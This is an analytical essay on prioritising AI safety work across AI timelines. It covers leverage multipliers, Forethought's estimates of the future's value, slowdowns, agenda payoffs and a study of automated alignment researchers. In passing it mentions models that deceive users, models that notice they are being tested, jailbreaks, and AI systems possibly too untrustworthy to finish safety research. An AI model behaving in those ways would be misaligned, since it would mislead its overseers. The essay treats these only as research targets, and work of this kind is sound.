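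Some long-term work can't be put off. Delaney cites some international agreements and movement building, which need many steps in sequence or years of growth. Outreach to secondary-school students helps only once they have trained and started work, and a politician who starts in a state legislature may need a decade to reach national office.

It is less clear how much alignment research is like this. Ord questioned how far ahead such staged research needs to start, because the business examples he knew of had lead times of a couple of years at most. If a large team could finish a theory in three years, work on it doesn't need to start fifteen years early. Work on a theory that depends on a series of conceptual breakthroughs might, but researchers often can't tell which kind of problem they have until they are some way into it.

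Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that slow research can be useful even if advanced AI arrives soon. Future AI systems could finish an incomplete theory quickly, perhaps doing ten years of human work in a few months. He therefore thinks the most important work for humans now is to develop such theories far enough to give those systems clear directions. His main example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goal-directed decision-makers are and how they reason.

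Commenters on the post questioned several steps in this argument:

- Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that someone has to decide to spend AI labour on the theory, so a research direction that company leaders don't respect may never get any.
- John Wentworth replied that outside researchers could use publicly available models instead, because no company has a lasting lead. Lucas Teixeira doubted this, since companies with automated research would probably keep most of their computing power for themselves.
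- A commenter named Charbel-Raphaël guessed that short timelines still make long-term research about ten times less useful, and that a flawed theory could send AI researchers in the wrong direction.
- Another objected that AI systems capable enough to finish the theory might not be trustworthy enough to do it.

The tenfold figure is a guess, but a researcher who accepted it would still need a strong reason to choose unfinished theory over safeguards that will be ready in time. Agendas differ in how much of their value they keep in scenarios they weren't aimed at, so a full model has to estimate this for each one.

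### Politics, and Delaney's overall view

Political conditions can also give work aimed at late scenarios more leverage. Delaney suggests that anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to calls for AI safety regulation may do better by preparing for a later government. This argument depends on that judgment of one administration and applies much more to regulation than to technical research.

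Access to AI companies matters more for technical research, and that access may decline over time. Many safety researchers currently work at or with the leading companies, which makes their methods more likely to be adopted. Forethought expects this influence to shrink as the field becomes more crowded, governments take control of projects or the lead passes to China. The same person could therefore have good reason both to plan a lobbying campaign for the 2030s and to finish a monitoring tool this year.

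Delaney finds it hard to say how all these considerations balance out. He leans slightly towards short timelines and suggests focusing on those around the 30th percentile, which would be early 2029 on Kokotajlo's distribution. He calls this very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh their impact across every timeline by its probability. He also thinks that people should specialise even if they agree on the probabilities, with staff at AI companies and in key government jobs concentrating on very short timelines and secondary-school students on longer ones. The last consideration he lists is that the best futures may be easier to reach when there is more time, so the comparison depends on the value of the future as well as the risk of losing it.

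One reader suggested replacing the list with a table of specific actions by time period, with a rough level of leverage in each cell. This table is the general formula without the probabilities. It would also show which actions are worth doing no matter when AI arrives, which a single leverage figure for each date can't show.

### Levin's calculation

In *Timelines to what?* (2026), Trevor Levin of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a major funder of AI safety, puts numbers on leverage and combines them with a distribution over dates. The dates are for when people make the most important decisions about AI, not for when AI reaches a certain capability. Some of these decisions have probably already been made. Others will come just before or after AI systems become able to threaten human survival, and if humanity avoids that danger, many will come later, when people decide what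 to do with AI's abilities. Levin calls the share of these decisions made in a given period the period's decision importance.

This distribution is later than a capabilities forecast. Levin largely defers on capabilities to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He summarises Greenblatt's views as a 25% chance of fully automated AI R&D by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. But in conversation, Greenblatt endorsed putting only about 15% of decision importance before 2029, with 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after 2036.

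Levin then multiplies each share by an estimate of leverage. He gives work aimed at the period before 2029 three times the leverage of work aimed at 2029–2036, and work aimed at the period after 2036 a third. He bases these estimates on two of Greenblatt's arguments, neglectedness and tractability. The products add up to 103.3, so he rescales them to total 100%.

| Period | Decision importance | Multiplier | Product | Rescaled share |
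|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45.0 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25.0 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20.0 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The period before 2029 goes from the smallest share to the largest, and the period after 2036 does the opposite. Levin calls the result the DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

He illustrates it with someone deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make them 40% more effective in each later year until the end of 2036, after which it would make no difference. In a simple calculation where transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the person works for seven years without the degree, or for five years at 1.4 times the impact with it, which also comes to seven. If the calculation uses a range of arrival dates instead,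 the degree comes out slightly ahead.

Decision importance favours the degree more clearly, but adding leverage favours starting work immediately. The scores below give each period's work the weight of that period and leave out the years after 2036, when the degree no longer matters. By decision importance alone, starting immediately scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and taking the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With the leverage multipliers, starting immediately scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, while the degree still scores 63 because the student would miss the two years in which their work counts most.

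The multipliers are the weakest part of the calculation. Levin says they are quite possibly totally wrong, because he adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey. He thinks the arguments for larger ratios are about as good as those for smaller ones. However, the advice about the degree doesn't require an early multiplier as high as 3. The two options tie at 1.2 (15 × 1.2 = 18), and any higher multiplier favours starting work immediately.

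The growth rates from Forethought's note can be used to check that figure separately. The midpoint of the period before 2029 is about five years earlier than that of 2029–2036. On the logarithmic model, five years of 25% annual growth would make early work about 3.1 times as valuable, close to Levin's 3, while 10% growth would make it 1.6 times as valuable, still above 1.2. Neglectedness alone could therefore justify his advice to this student, though a degree that raised someone's impact by 150% would be worth taking even with a multiplier of 3.

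A modeller who adapts the method has to avoid counting risk twice. Decision importance already reflects how much is at stake in a period, so the greater danger of early AI isn't a reason to raise the multiplier again. Another problem is that the degree example treats work as useful only for decisions made at about the same time. This makes some sense for policy advice, which has to reach people as they decide. A research result from 2027 could still influence a decision in 2034, so the 44% on the period before 2029 doesn't mean that 44% of a research budget should go to projects that finish by then.

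Levin doesn't rule out taking a master's degree or preparing for longer timelines. He is unsure whether the AI safety field divides its effort very differently from his final percentages.

### Research for after a slowdown

In a footnote, Levin distinguishes the degree from research aimed at longer timelines. The problem will be less neglected by the time the student graduates, which lowers the degree's value, but graduates can use the degree in whatever situation they find. Research aimed at longer timelines loses value for the same reason, and it is also less tractable because researchers have to guess what AI development will look like many years from now. By this reasoning, research that is useful only after a long slowdown should get a lower multiplier than the one-third he gives to the whole period after 2036.

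That reasoning is weaker if the slowdown starts soon and keeps today's AI methods in place. If governments froze the training of larger models in 2029 for ten years, the systems researchers study in 2038 would closely resemble those they study in 2026. Interpretability work on current language models could remain relevant throughout. The penalty for guesswork depends on how much the technology changes, and the calendar date is only a rough guide to that.

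Few slowdowns would preserve current methods so completely. The deal in AI 2040, for example, stops development only briefly, so methods would keep changing. Research on the general behaviour of trained neural networks would probably remain useful for longer than research on a particular company's models. A slowdown that starts in 2035, after several years of racing, would not preserve the methods of 2026, and Levin's footnote applies to it in full.

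Alignment research could be less neglected in a slowdown than in an equally late scenario without one. A government that takes the risk seriously enough to stop its own companies would probably also pay for alignment research. If this funding made total work on the problem ten times larger, one more unit of ordinary research would be worth a tenth as much under the logarithmic model.

Research with long serial stages is an exception, because people who arrive later can't make up the lost time. Suppose the slowdown lasts from January 2029 to January 2039, and a theory needs eleven years however many people work on it. Researchers who start in January 2027 finish a year before the slowdown ends. Those who wait for the slowdown to begin finish a year too late, even with ten times the budget. In this example, an early start is decisive only for projects that need between ten and twelve years,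 since shorter ones can safely wait for the larger teams and longer ones miss the deadline either way.

AI labour could shrink that range. If capable AI systems become available for research midway through the slowdown, as in AI 2040, they might finish the remaining stages much faster than people could, so an eleven-year project started in 2029 might still finish on time. The case for starting slow theoretical work now is therefore strongest if the slowdown begins soon, lasts about as long as the research needs and keeps AI too weak to do the research itself.

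## Counting the value of the future that the work protects

Delaney's last consideration was that the best futures may be easier to reach when there is more time. Comparisons of leverage usually leave this out because they treat every percentage point of averted takeover risk as equally valuable. But humanity could keep control of AI and still end up under a permanent dictatorship, or lose most of its population in a war. Averting takeover does less good in scenarios where the future would probably go badly anyway.

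Taylor and MacAskill tried to measure this in their January 2026 note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They separate two ways of affecting the long-term future. Takeover impact is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without takeover. Trajectory impact is the chance of avoiding takeover multiplied by the improvement in the value of that future, for instance from preventing an AI-assisted coup.

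Let P be the chance of avoiding takeover and K the value of the future if humanity avoids it. K runs from 0, the value of a future after takeover, to 1, the best achievable future. If someone's work raises P from P₀ to P₁ and K from K₀ to K₁, the total gain, given in a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, is

**ΔEV = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)**

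Suppose some work raises P from 0.70 to 0.72 and K from 0.27 to 0.28. The takeover impact is 0.02 × 0.27 = 0.0054, and the trajectory impact is 0.72 × 0.01 = 0.0072. Most alignment research aims to raise P, and the value of raising P is proportional to K. If K differs between scenarios, a model that counts only risk reduction gives some scenarios too much weight and others too little.

### The three scenarios

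The note's three dates for full automation, the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045, have different political and economic conditions. In the 2027 scenario, the world looks much as it does now. Few governments or industries outside software have adopted AI widely, and no binding international agreement covers it. Progress then speeds up sharply, mainly through better software, so one company or government could gain a lead large enough to dominate everyone else (a decisive strategic advantage).

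By 2035, society has had almost a decade to get used to AI at roughly today's level or better. AI tools may have improved public debate, or AI propaganda may have damaged it. The US is still more likely to lead, but China has a substantial chance. By 2045, the two are about even, and AI is part of ordinary economic life.

These differences affect K in opposite directions. Extra time brings more warning, more research and more help from AI systems that people can still control. It also means more years in which someone could release an engineered pandemic or start a war between great powers, and a greater chance that authoritarian governments will shape what follows.

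### Four probabilities

To estimate K, Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all of the future's expected value comes from the chance of a near-best future. They think that such a future is very unlikely unless humanity meets four conditions over roughly the next century:

- No group of fewer than 20 people gains control of approximately all the world's resources.
- No other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, causes extinction or does lasting damage to civilisation.
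- Enough people with influence start with values that careful reflection would turn into near-best ones.
- Those people avoid failures of reflection, such as fixing their values too early, and failures of aggregation, in which groups with different values cannot reach good bargains.

Each probability is conditional on humanity having avoided takeover and met the conditions above it, so multiplying the four gives the probability of meeting them all. A fifth term is the chance of a near-best future once all four conditions hold. The authors set it to 1 because they had no strong view on how it varies with timelines. The totals are therefore useful for comparing dates, but they overstate K.

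| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No reflection or aggregation failure | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
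| Published total | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product of the four | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.0436 | 0.0681 | 0.0420 |

Taylor's published total for 2045 is 0.14, but her four probabilities multiply to 0.157. The total may come from an earlier draft, since a figure of 50% for good enough values would give 0.14. MacAskill's 2045 total is also off by about 0.001, which could be rounding. With these corrections, Taylor and MacAskill both still value 2035 most, then 2027, then 2045, though MacAskill's figures for 2027 and 2045 are almost equal.

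Taylor's totals are about four times as high as MacAskill's, mainly because MacAskill sets a stricter standard for good enough values. He gives some weight to the view that only people who already lean towards utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, would meet it. The difference cancels out when either author compares two dates, but it matters when comparing takeover work with trajectory work. If P is 0.70, adding one percentage point to K in 2035 is worth 2.5 times as much as adding one to P on Taylor's figures, and about 10 times as much on MacAskill's. A smaller K also has further to rise, but neither author estimates how hard it is to raise K by a point.

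### Where the differences between dates come from

Taylor and MacAskill name extreme concentration of power as the main reason that K is lower on short timelines, but in the table it directly accounts for little of the gap. Moving from 2027 to 2035 multiplies Taylor's chance of avoiding extreme concentration by 1.05, of good enough values by 1.14, and of avoiding reflection and aggregation failures by 1.10. For MacAskill, the factors are 1.08, 1.22 and 1.21. Concentration also has an indirect effect, because both think that control by perhaps a hundred people, which is not extreme by their definition, would make good values less likely.

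The estimates for good values and successful reflection have the least support. Taylor describes hers as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection. If he gave successful reflection the same probability for every date, K would be 30% higher in 2035 than in 2027, instead of 56%.

Taylor's reasoning about reflection includes a selection effect. A society that gets through a rushed 2027 scenario without a takeover, coup or catastrophe has shown more competence than one that does so after twenty years of preparation. It may therefore handle the remaining problems better, which raises K on short timelines. On long timelines, she worries more about "meme wars", in which AI systems spread ideas that change people's values in ways they would not endorse.

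### Chinese influence

The authors attribute the low value of the 2045 scenario mainly to the growing influence of authoritarian governments such as China's. Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive strategic advantage at 10% in 2027, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045. MacAskill's figures imply about 5%, 15% and 30% for the same years. Both put the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China gains that advantage. Taylor's estimate of the same risk if the US gains it falls from 22% in 2027 to 7% in 2045.

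Forethought gives some reasons why the US might lose its lead on longer timelines, though one reader objected that the note barely explains this. Western companies lead now, and the US controls key parts of the hardware supply chain, but with more time Chinese companies could overtake them and China could make its own advanced chips. Later intelligence explosions are also more likely to depend on expanding chip production than on software alone, and China may be better at expanding industry quickly.

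That last reason draws on Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion*, which distinguishes explosions driven by software, by AI technology including chips, and by the whole industrial base. A software explosion would most likely start in the US. An industrial explosion, which needs factories, power stations and mines, may be more likely to involve China and the Gulf states because they have strong industrial bases and permissive regulation. The paper also predicts that an industrial explosion would spread power more broadly, which should reduce the risk of extreme concentration. MacAskill's estimates reflect this. His chance that any country gains a decisive advantage falls from 90% to 60% between 2027 and 2045, while Taylor's total falls only from 95% to 85%.

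These are reasons to expect China's chances to improve, but they don't establish a rise from 10% to 50%. No separate argument supports the estimated 50% risk of extreme concentration under a Chinese advantage. Both authors use that risk estimate, so their agreement on the ranking is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be.

This assumption directly affects Taylor's ranking less than the objection suggests. Suppose China's chance of a decisive advantage stayed at 10% on every timeline and the US made up the difference. By her method, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration would be about 88% in 2035 and 90% in 2045. Her totals would become 0.30 for 2035 and 0.19 for 2045. The 2045 timeline would still come last because of her low estimates for values and reflection, which also depend partly on her views on China. If she used her 2035 estimates for both, 2045 would tie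 with 2035.

China's influence could also raise K in one respect. MacAskill credits Taylor with the argument that surviving a meme war might require state control over information, which would favour a Chinese lead.

### The decision rule

For work on takeover risk, leverage is the achievable risk reduction, Δr, multiplied by K. Work aimed at 2027 therefore has more leverage than work aimed at 2035 if

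**Δr(2027) / Δr(2035) > K(2035) / K(2027)**

On Taylor's published totals, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by at least 1.29 points (0.27 / 0.21) in the 2027 scenario to produce as much expected value. On MacAskill's, they would need to cut it by at least 1.54 points (0.068 / 0.044). The unrounded products raise these thresholds to 1.31 and 1.56. On the note's figures, work aimed at 2045 beats work aimed at 2035 only if its risk reduction is 58–93% larger. Correcting Taylor's arithmetic narrows that range to 62–75%.

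This threshold explains why Forethought advises funders to focus on later dates than people doing direct work should. Forethought finds it plausible that people who can start immediately meet the threshold for 2027 and is less convinced that funders do, but it doesn't estimate Δr for either group. As a rough check, the logarithmic model's advantage of 2 to 6 for labour aimed at 2027 exceeds both authors' thresholds, but the ratio of about 1 for a donor whose investments grow as fast as the field exceeds neither.

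### Adding the probabilities

Including the scenario probabilities, which the note sets aside, gives the rule a planner needs:

**Δr(short) / Δr(medium) > [p(medium) / p(short)] × [K(medium) / K(short)]**

Here each scenario has to represent a range of dates, and the ranges together have to cover every future. Short means arrival by the end of 2028, medium means 2029 to 2036, and long means anything later. The K estimates are for 2027, 2035 and 2045. Ord's *Broad Timelines* divides Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term, which gives the three ranges probabilities of about 28%, 48% and 24%.

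Other forecasters differ widely on the short scenario. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gives a probability of at least 60% that an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts full automation of AI R&D by the same date at a bit below 30%. The author raised this estimate from about 15% after AI systems completed large software projects that would take people months or years. It is now close to Kokotajlo's, although his milestone is broader.

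Work aimed at the short scenario needs to reduce risk by more than work aimed at the medium one, and the following table shows how much more. For the top and bottom rows, I assumed that the remaining probability is split between the medium and long scenarios in Kokotajlo's proportions.

| p(short) | p(medium) | Ratio needed, Taylor's K | Ratio needed, MacAskill's K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 57% | 4.9 | 5.9 |
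| 28% | 48% | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 60% | 27% | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The choice of forecaster changes the answer by a factor of more than eight, while the choice between Taylor's and MacAskill's values changes it by a factor of 1.2. If the short scenario has a 28% probability, the threshold lies within the logarithmic model's range of ratios, 2 to 6, so a researcher's choice depends on how fast they expect the field to grow. If the probability is 60%, even work that would achieve somewhat less in the short scenario should be aimed at that scenario.

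The three dates also leave a gap where many forecasters center their estimates. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, gives a median of late 2032 in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), on deliberately conservative assumptions. If K rises linearly between 2027 and 2035, its value at the end of 2032 is only 19% higher than in 2027 on Taylor's figures and 35% higher on MacAskill's. Using 2035 to represent the whole medium period therefore makes the case against short timelines look somewhat stronger than it is.

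### Work that improves the future

For trajectory work, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on longer timelines, such as 2045, because it thinks takeover is less likely on them. It is unsure whether people can improve the future more on long timelines or short ones. With more time, ideas about how to do so may get much better, since researchers have only recently analysed threats such as AI-enabled coups in depth. But the safety community is expected to lose influence over AI projects, which would make it harder to win attention for unusual concerns such as the welfare of digital minds.

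This recommendation also changes once the scenarios have probabilities. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% in the short scenario, 70% in the medium one and 80% in the long one (these figures are invented). Multiplying each by Kokotajlo's probability for that scenario gives 0.17, 0.34 and 0.19. The medium scenario ranks first unless people can improve the future at least 1.75 times as much in the long one. Someone who shares Ord's median of 2038 would put about half the probability on later dates, and the long scenario would then rank first.

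Greenblatt thinks most people should focus on short timelines. The counterargument he finds most sympathetic is that much of the work should go towards better futures, and that such work has more leverage on long timelines. He currently accepts neither claim but is very uncertain about both.

### How easily the ranking reverses

Taylor and MacAskill first expected K to be highest on longer timelines, because short ones seemed so chaotic. Making the estimates left them less sure, largely because they had not fully appreciated how much China's prospects improve with time. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same estimates made on a different day, could easily rank 2027 highest. They consider the note's main point to be that K needs to be counted, and they treat the numbers as secondary.

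Their warning fits the arithmetic. Raising two of Taylor's 2027 estimates by eight percentage points each, good values from 57% to 65% and successful reflection from 50% to 58%, would lift that total to 0.278, just above the total for 2035. Few people could justify an estimate of humanity's capacity for moral reflection to within eight percentage points.

The ranking also depends on the assumption that only near-best futures matter much. If a future without takeover that fails one of the four conditions were worth 0.1 on average instead of nothing, the 2035 scenario would be worth 20% more than the 2027 scenario on Taylor's figures and 16% more on MacAskill's, down from 31% and 56%. Many people would value a peaceful, prosperous but imperfect future at far more than a tenth of the best one, and for them K would differ even less between the two dates.

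### Applying the estimate to slowdowns

The note has no slowdown scenario, and its 2045 figures are a poor substitute because they describe a world where either China or the US probably gains a decisive advantage. A verified deal like the one in AI 2040 is partly meant to prevent that. If a deal halved both countries' chances of a decisive advantage, Taylor's method would put the chance of avoiding extreme concentration at about 86% and raise the 2045 total from 0.157 to 0.18. If the extra time and cooperation also brought her estimates for values and reflection up to their 2035 levels, the total would be 0.29, higher than in any of her scenarios. But a deal would guarantee the Chinese government a share of control, which both authors would probably count against the deal.

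Within a single scenario, K multiplies every agenda's payoff equally, so it can't change which agenda is best there, but it does change how much the scenario counts in the total. In the invented example with near-term safeguards, interpretability and long-horizon theory, suppose the future after a pause of years were worth 1.31 times as much as the future in the other two scenarios, which is the ratio between Taylor's values for 2035 and 2027. Theory's total would rise from 0.555 to 0.695, just above interpretability at 0.687 but still below safeguards at 0.859. Theory would overtake safeguards only if the future after a pause were worth at least 1.72 times as much, a larger gap than either author finds between 2027 and 2035.

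## How the payoff of a research agenda changes from scenario to scenario

Levin's multipliers and Forethought's estimates of K apply to whole periods, so they can help a funder decide whether the years before 2029 deserve more weight than the years after 2036, but not whether to fund evaluations or theory. That choice requires an estimate of each agenda's payoff in each scenario. Experts have rated research agendas against each other, but nobody seems to have published separate ratings for short and long timelines, or for futures with and without a slowdown.

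### What experts have rated

The broadest rating comes from O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*. They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people did so. They marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed with two statements about each area:

- Importance: solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage.
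- Tractability: about $10 million of extra investment over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers and multiplied the two averages, so the highest possible score was 25. They dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings. The table below shows six of the remaining 76. Two are about evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave), two are about interpretability, and two are about agent foundations.

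| Area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 3 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 | 14 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 13 |
| Feature and circuit analysis (interpretability) | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 60 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 | 53 |
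| Embedded agency (agents that are part of the world they reason about) | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 59 |

Evaluations rank well above agent foundations, and interpretability areas appear at both ends of the ranking. Respondents largely agreed about applying interpretability methods, but feature and circuit analysis, which studies what individual parts of a network compute, had the second-highest disagreement of any area. A model that treats interpretability as one agenda averages over that difference. The samples are also tiny, with four people scoring the area of evaluating deception and eleven scoring embedded agency.

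The scores can't serve as payoffs, because they measure how strongly people agree that a reduction in risk is significant, not how large it is. Someone could think that solving one area would cut risk by one percentage point and solving another would cut it by five, and still strongly agree that both reductions are significant.

The tractability statement also has a scenario built into it, because it covers only two years. A theory that needs ten years scores badly even if the respondent expects a fifteen-year pause. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions put long-term work at a disadvantage. The score for evaluating deception is 1.8 times the score for embedded agency. About half of that gap comes from tractability and the other half from importance, so respondents also expected less benefit from solving embedded agency. Their importance ratings may still depend on when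 they thought advanced AI would arrive, which the survey didn't cover.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend some work for the next two years and other work for the next two to five, but these periods are lengths of funding programmes and don't vary with AI timelines. A second rating, which covers only security, appears in Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*. It announces a paper that the AI security company wrote with the research organisation RAND and others, drawing on more than 20 experts. It has one list of ten priorities for importance and another for cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective priorities are shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response, while the most important ones tend to need large institutions or governments. The announcement has no separate lists for different timelines.

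### What determines a payoff

A modeller who wants scenario-specific payoffs therefore has to build them up from the properties of each agenda. One way is to split the payoff into steps:

**v(i, s) = P(finished in time) × P(still applies) × P(someone uses it) × G**

G is what the work achieves if people use it. Each probability is conditional on scenario *s* occurring and the earlier steps succeeding. If an interpretability project has a 50% chance of finishing in time, an 80% chance of working on the systems that matter and a 50% chance of being used, its payoff is 0.2 × G.

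The first probability depends on how much serial time the agenda needs. Nobody seems to have published estimates of this for each agenda, and tractability scores are a poor substitute because they don't separate a shortage of time from a shortage of money. Evaluations probably need the least serial time. A team can write a new test after seeing a new system, so a few months' warning may be enough. Interpretability needs little time to apply existing tools but much more to reach a deep understanding of how a model reasons. Respondents rated that deeper work 5.0 for importance but only 3.5 for tractability, and O'Brien and colleagues think areas like this probably need larger programmes lasting several years. Agent foundations may need the most time, since researchers are still working out which definitions to use.

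The second probability depends on how closely the agenda is tied to today's AI methods. A test for whether a language model deceives its users may be of little use for a system built differently. Tests also go out of date when the methods stay the same, because they become too easy for more capable models. Interpretability tools for current neural networks would probably need some reworking for a different kind of network, and they might be useless for a system that isn't a neural network at all. Agent foundations depends least on current methods because it studies decision-makers in general, but that generality means someone still has to connect the theory to the systems engineers build.

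The third probability is the easiest to forget. Companies and government institutes already run evaluations, so a good new one has users waiting. But in a race where nobody would delay a system that fails, even a perfect evaluation would do almost nothing to reduce risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) includes safety tests in a model of when to launch very advanced AI, and he writes that their value depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to respond to the results. In his model, a system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe passes a test 20% of the time, one with a 20% chance passes 80% of the time, and one with a 10% chance passes 90% of the time. The tests can therefore identify terrible systems but can't reliably separate moderately dangerous ones from safer ones.

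Interpretability research requires access to a model's internals, which usually only company staff have. Agent foundations research requires a developer willing to change how it builds AI because of a theory, which seems much more likely in a long pause than in the last months of a race.

The following table applies this reasoning to four scenarios. The entries are rough judgments, and a modeller could reasonably move several up or down by one step.

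| Scenario | Evaluations | Interpretability | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI soon, no slowdown | Medium: ready in time, but companies may ignore bad results | Medium: current tools help, but deeper understanding comes too late | Very low, unless AI systems finish the theory |
| AI soon, slowdown of months just before the most dangerous systems | High: results help decide when to resume | High: researchers can study the systems that matter | Low, unless AI systems finish the theory |
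| Pause of years that starts early | Medium: current tests go out of date, but skill in testing lasts | High: there is time for slow work on similar systems | High, if the theory's stages fit into the pause |
| AI late, no slowdown | Low to medium: present tests are obsolete | Low to medium, depending on how far methods change | Medium: there is time to finish, but perhaps nobody to apply it |

### How well work transfers

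Transfer is the share of a piece of work's value that remains if a different scenario occurs from the one it was aimed at. Greenblatt expects that, in most areas, work aimed at short timelines will transfer fairly well to longer ones without doing much harm. He thinks transfer from long timelines to short ones tends to look worse in practice.

The value a project keeps outside the scenario it was aimed at can change which project is the better choice. Suppose AI has a 28% chance of arriving soon and a 72% chance of arriving late, and that each of two projects is worth 1 in the scenario it was aimed at. If the short-timeline project keeps 70% of its value when AI arrives late, its expected value is 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.7, or 0.78. If the long-timeline project keeps only 10% when AI arrives soon, its expected value is 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.1, or 0.75. The short-timeline project is slightly better even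 though its scenario is much less likely. If both projects kept 70%, the long-timeline project would be better, with an expected value of 0.92 compared with 0.78.

Greenblatt's claim seems right for evaluations. A team that spends 2027 testing language models for deception will learn how to design tests, notice when a model recognises that it is being tested, and explain the results to officials. Much of that skill would still be useful in 2040, even if all the tests were obsolete.

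In agent foundations, the second half of the claim seems to hold, because a company facing dangerous systems in 2029 can't use an unfinished theory. But a transfer rate measures how much of its own value a project keeps in another scenario, so a project with a high rate may still do little good there. In the invented example with three agendas, near-term safeguards keep 30% of their value in a pause of years, while theory keeps less than 2% of its value if there is no slowdown. This is the pattern Greenblatt describes, yet in the pause, money spent on theory still does ten times as much good as the same amount spent on safeguards. If short-timeline work can't replace the theory, someone has to fund the theory for the pause to go well.

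### Handing an unfinished theory to AI

Agent foundations has a low payoff on short timelines only if human researchers have to finish the theory. Nesov thinks AI systems could finish it instead, and points out that even incomplete research gives people more directions to choose from when they assign research to those systems. Without it, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to pursue. This argument holds even if long timelines are unlikely, and it matters less for interpretability, which could plausibly be useful soon anyway. David Manheim, who agreed with Nesov in a comment, added that superintelligence may take a long time even if the first very capable AI systems arrive soon, and that aligning those first systems wouldn't necessarily solve the problem of aligning superintelligence.

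Charbel-Raphaël, who guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful, objected that time spent on deep theory can't be spent on safeguards or policy. He thought it might be better to give future AI systems less but better guidance, perhaps about research methods or verification. He also asked whether people who already work on long-term theory might be looking for reasons to continue.

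Even with a tenfold penalty, theory keeps more value than in a model that treats unfinished work as nearly worthless. In the invented example, theory's payoff of 3.0 in a pause would fall to 0.3 with no slowdown, instead of 0.05. Its total would rise from 0.555 to 0.705, ahead of interpretability but still behind safeguards. Nesov's argument can therefore change a ranking without making theory the best choice.

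### What automated researchers have done

Whether AI systems could take over alignment research depends on which kinds of it they can do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on several benchmarks, and the agent then tried again, continuing for up to 48 hours.

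The agents found methods that reduced all ten problems while largely preserving the models' general abilities. The methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%.

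The comparison favours the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so is partly luck. The paper treats the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine those methods.

One part of the experiment bears directly on Nesov's argument. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well, which suggests that the agents didn't need a person to choose their direction.

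But every run began with the same survey of published human research. When the researchers removed that survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%, though the researchers tried this only once. Of the agents' methods for sycophancy, 98% were variations on one published approach. Existing research therefore seems to have steered the agents even when no individual person did. This supports Nesov's claim that the stock of written work matters, but the evidence comes from a field that already had many papers and working methods, and agent foundations has much less for an agent to copy.

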